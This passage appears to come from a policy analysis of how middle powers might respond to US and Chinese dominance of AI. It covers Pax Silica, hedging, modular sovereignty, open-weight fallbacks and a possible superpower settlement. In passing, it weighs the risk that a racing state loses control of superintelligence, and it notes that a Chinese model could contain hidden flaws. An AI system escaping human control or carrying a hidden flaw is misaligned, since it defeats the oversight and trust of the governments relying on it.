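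A smaller group went further on 15 November, when the seven countries that had launched Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes five working groups and shared definitions of the technology and infrastructure members should protect, but mentions no treaty obligations. Germany and the Netherlands, which make the most advanced lithography machines, did not sign.

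### China's organisation and the pressure to choose

Xi Jinping launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. It has 29 founding members, by Brookings' count, and promotes Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American technology. Anyone can download those models without joining, so the main benefits of membership are probably China's goodwill and a say in a forum that Washington does not run.

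Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. In June it became the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica, which wanted its large reserves of critical minerals, and it then joined the Chinese organisation. This was ordinary caution for a country that borders both China and Russia, but it alarmed officials in Washington.

The State Department drafted a letter in response, which Reuters revealed on 14 August. It is addressed to the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser American text, in June. In the draft, the department warns them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and that nobody can combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether officials might still change it.

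The threat is only as strong as the benefits a country would lose. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, Kazakhstan would lose its part in a non-binding declaration, and the United States would lose a source of minerals. Japan has much more to lose because it depends on the United States for its defence, but it has shown no sign of joining the Chinese group.

The draft never names China, and Brookings thinks this omission matters more than the threat to Kazakhstan. An American official could call a joint European and Japanese AI project "duplicative" too. Middle powers that wanted to build something together would then have to ask whether their membership of Pax Silica allowed it.

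### The Vassal's Wager

Siding fully with a superpower is the Vassal's Wager, a bet that the superpower will win the race to superintelligence and then respect its ally's sovereignty. Amadori and colleagues consider this a poor bet because so many things have to go right.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the race ends without a major war, an 85% chance that the winner keeps control of its AI, a 60% chance that the winner is the country's ally, and a 50% chance that the ally then respects the country's sovereignty. The 85% comes from the risk of losing control that Roussel and colleagues assign to a state that races, and the other figures are invented. If an enemy's victory would end the country's independence, siding with the superpower succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 20%.

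A country that stays neutral doesn't have to guess the winner, but the race still affects it, and neither superpower owes it anything. If each superpower has a 30% chance of respecting a neutral country, the country's chance is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.3, which is also about 20%. Siding with a superpower is the better choice for a country whose ally is clearly ahead or treats allies much better than neutral countries. For decades, most American allies have believed that the United States meets both conditions, though they are now less sure about the second.

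Neither choice reduces the risk of war or of losing control of superintelligence. Allies that supply chips, money and electricity may increase both risks by speeding up the race. But if no state gains a decisive strategic advantage, the superpower will still need its allies, and siding with it will be much like the bargain Japan has had with the United States since 1951.

### Terms for a country that aligns

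Chatham House thinks siding with a superpower can be the most rational choice, particularly for a country that faces an acute threat or has few engineers. It is quick, and it spares the country the cost of building its own systems. But the country may have to adopt its patron's standards, lose access to the rival bloc's technology and markets, and have no recourse if its patron's priorities change.

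Chatham House advises a country that sides with a superpower to aim for "informed dependence". The country would negotiate a bilateral agreement as it commits, while the superpower still wants its land, electricity or market. The agreement would set out each side's obligations, guarantee access, settle who controls the country's data, and specify when either side may suspend the arrangement. The country would also employ enough experts of its own to test foreign systems and replace them if the terms got worse.

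The Pax Silica Declaration contains none of these terms. A clause requiring 30 days' notice before a suspension, for example, could have helped in June by giving hospitals and banks time to move to another model. Washington could still have broken the clause, but only by breaking a specific promise to a named ally. The exit option is more dependable because the country can prepare it without anyone's consent.

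### What hedging requires

A hedging country buys from several foreign suppliers and builds its own systems only where it could not tolerate losing them, such as in defence. Chatham House's example is Japan, which relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing and frontier models, works with SoftBank and other domestic firms on telecommunications, and invests in Japanese-language models for government services.

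This takes more skill than siding with one superpower. A ministry has to write contracts that require rival products to work together, and it needs staff who can connect an American cloud to a Chinese model and a European privacy tool. Otherwise it will come to depend on one supplier, as its data is stored in that supplier's formats and its staff learn only that supplier's tools. Chatham House also wants governments to reserve money and agree on substitutes in advance, so that they can quickly replace a supplier that cuts them off. This approach costs more than buying everything from one company, and each supplier's government may distrust a customer that also deals with the others.

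Exclusive membership makes hedging harder still. Chatham House names Singapore and Japan as the countries best suited to hedging, but both were among the first signatories of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Spreading their spending across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would help if one company failed or raised its prices, but not if the US government restricted all three. To guard against that, they need a supplier outside American jurisdiction, which at the frontier mostly means a Chinese one.

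The draft letter concerns membership of organisations, so a Japanese bank could still run a Chinese model on its own computers. But Washington wants its partners to rely less on Chinese models, and could next ask them to keep those models out of government offices. A hedging country should decide in advance in which of its systems it would defend the use of Chinese models.

### Modular sovereignty

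Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", an option between hedging and independence. Middle powers would keep control of the parts of AI that matter most to them and accept depending on others for the rest. They would pool resources that need scale, such as large training runs, computing centres, energy and testing, and each country would use them to build its own applications. Factories could improve a shared model without giving competitors their data, because each would train the model on its own premises and share only the results.

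The plan concentrates on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other critical systems. Buyers in these sectors care about who operates a system and under whose laws, as well as its price. American companies are less established in these sectors than in office software. China is already formidable in robots, but a security service may refuse to allow a Chinese controller in a power station, whatever its price.

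The national projects that would form this base are small and slow:

| Project | Size | When it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Noetra, Japan | 44 investors, about 27,500 Nvidia processors | General model around fiscal 2028, robotics model around fiscal 2030 |
| South Korea's national models | Eight notable models in 2025 | Four more in the first half of 2026 |
| EU computing centres | Up to seven sites, up to €10 billion public and at least €20 billion private money | First sites around mid-2028 |

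The earliest expert forecast that Scher and colleagues cite for the automation of AI research is also 2028, so the European sites could open just as the leading developers begin to pull ahead faster. Brookings suggests that the coalition reduce its exposure to American export rules by stockpiling chips, supporting manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus, and training smaller specialised models that need less computing power. It accepts that none of this would close the gap with the frontier.

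Brookings estimates that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. Its best idea for raising the rest is public purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% of their spending would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the computing centres. If governments committed a fixed share of their budgets to the coalition's products, companies could borrow against the promised orders. Japanese and Korean firms could compete for European contracts, and European firms for Japanese and Korean ones.

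Trade rules limit this kind of favouritism, although they have exceptions for security. The first buyers, such as hospitals, might also have to choose weaker systems than the ones they wanted. Europe's record is mixed. Airbus succeeded with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital, and nobody in particular had to deliver a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

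### How far downloadable models protect a country

Most countries could have a fallback much sooner by downloading an open-weight model. Once a ministry has copied the weights to its own servers, neither the developer nor any government can switch the model off, so an order like the June directive would not affect it.

The best downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was about six months behind. The gap is wider in hacking and cyberdefence, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap with the strongest models is larger than these estimates.

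How much a lag matters depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every year, a model three months behind is about 16% weaker than the leader, which would hardly matter to most tax offices. If automated research cuts the doubling time to a month, the same model is only an eighth as capable as the leader. For cyberdefence, a lag of six and a half months makes the model about 31% weaker if capability doubles yearly. If it doubles monthly, the model has about one-ninetieth of the leader's capability and would be of little use against an attacker who had the leader's model. A downloaded model is therefore a good fallback in a trade dispute or a safety scare, but a poor one if the leader is pulling rapidly ahead.

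The supply of new models could also stop. Beijing is weighing limits on overseas access to some of its leading models, according to The Jerusalem Post. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind the leading model. If capability doubles every year, a copy that starts three months behind would be 15 months behind a year later, and about 58% weaker than the leader. A company that built a superintelligence would also be unlikely to give it away.

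A government that relies on a downloaded model needs computers it controls, because an American cloud company might have to obey the next order from Washington. A Chinese model could also contain hidden flaws that the government's testers miss. Ergo might be safer for some uses despite its longer lag, and it is just as hard to recall once downloaded.

Users also need to practise with the fallback. A hospital that has spent two years fitting its records and routines around one American model can't switch to another in an afternoon. It could run a tenth of its work on the downloaded model all year. The quality of that work would drop somewhat, but the hospital would find out what breaks while it still had the main system.

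### If Washington and Beijing settle matters themselves

Siding with a superpower, hedging between the two and relying on downloadable models all depend on rivalry between the United States and China. The United States seeks allies partly because it wants their help against China. A hedging country needs two sellers who compete for its business. Chinese developers have a reason to publish free models as long as doing so weakens their American rivals. A settlement between the two governments could weaken all three options.

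After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said that AI should always remain under human control. Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

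Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a column by Gideon Rachman, calls the meeting "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference where Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled much of Poland's future with no Polish government present. Rachman found the Shenzhen meeting chilling, although he thinks the three presidents agreed on nothing significant.

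A settlement between the superpowers might be good for middle powers. If the superpowers slowed down together, everyone else would be safer than any coalition could make them, and even a channel for discussing incidents would make an accidental war less likely. A settlement would be bad for middle powers if the superpowers agreed to keep the strongest models and chips from all other countries, perhaps in the name of keeping them from terrorists. Both superpowers could gain from such a deal, and neither would need anyone else's consent. US allies that had hoped to bargain by threatening to supply China would lose that leverage, because China would no longer be competing for their supplies.

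### Rachman's doubts and the case for cooperation

Rachman thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their problems worse. Much of what happened in the past year supports his view. Britain could not get an exemption from the June directive, and the Dutch government has responded to the MATCH Act by lobbying. If countries are this dependent, the superpowers may be able to punish any attempt to cooperate before it produces anything useful.

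But dependence is also the best reason for middle powers to cooperate. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need for cooperation, and recommends that Britain help. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea together have enough capital, technology and customers to preserve a real choice, even though European governments still compete to host each computing centre. Cooperation can also be useful long before it brings independence. Five countries that jointly tested a downloadable model and shared a reserve of chips to run it on would cope with the next shutdown better than five that had each planned alone.

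Washington has not always made its partners choose. Britain and Japan had joined the Paris declaration on AI safety by 10 November, and they signed the San Francisco Declaration five days later. But the Paris declaration takes no business away from American companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it too. If European and Japanese hospitals reserved their orders for the coalition's suppliers, the State Department would have to decide whether its allies' initiatives count as "duplicative".
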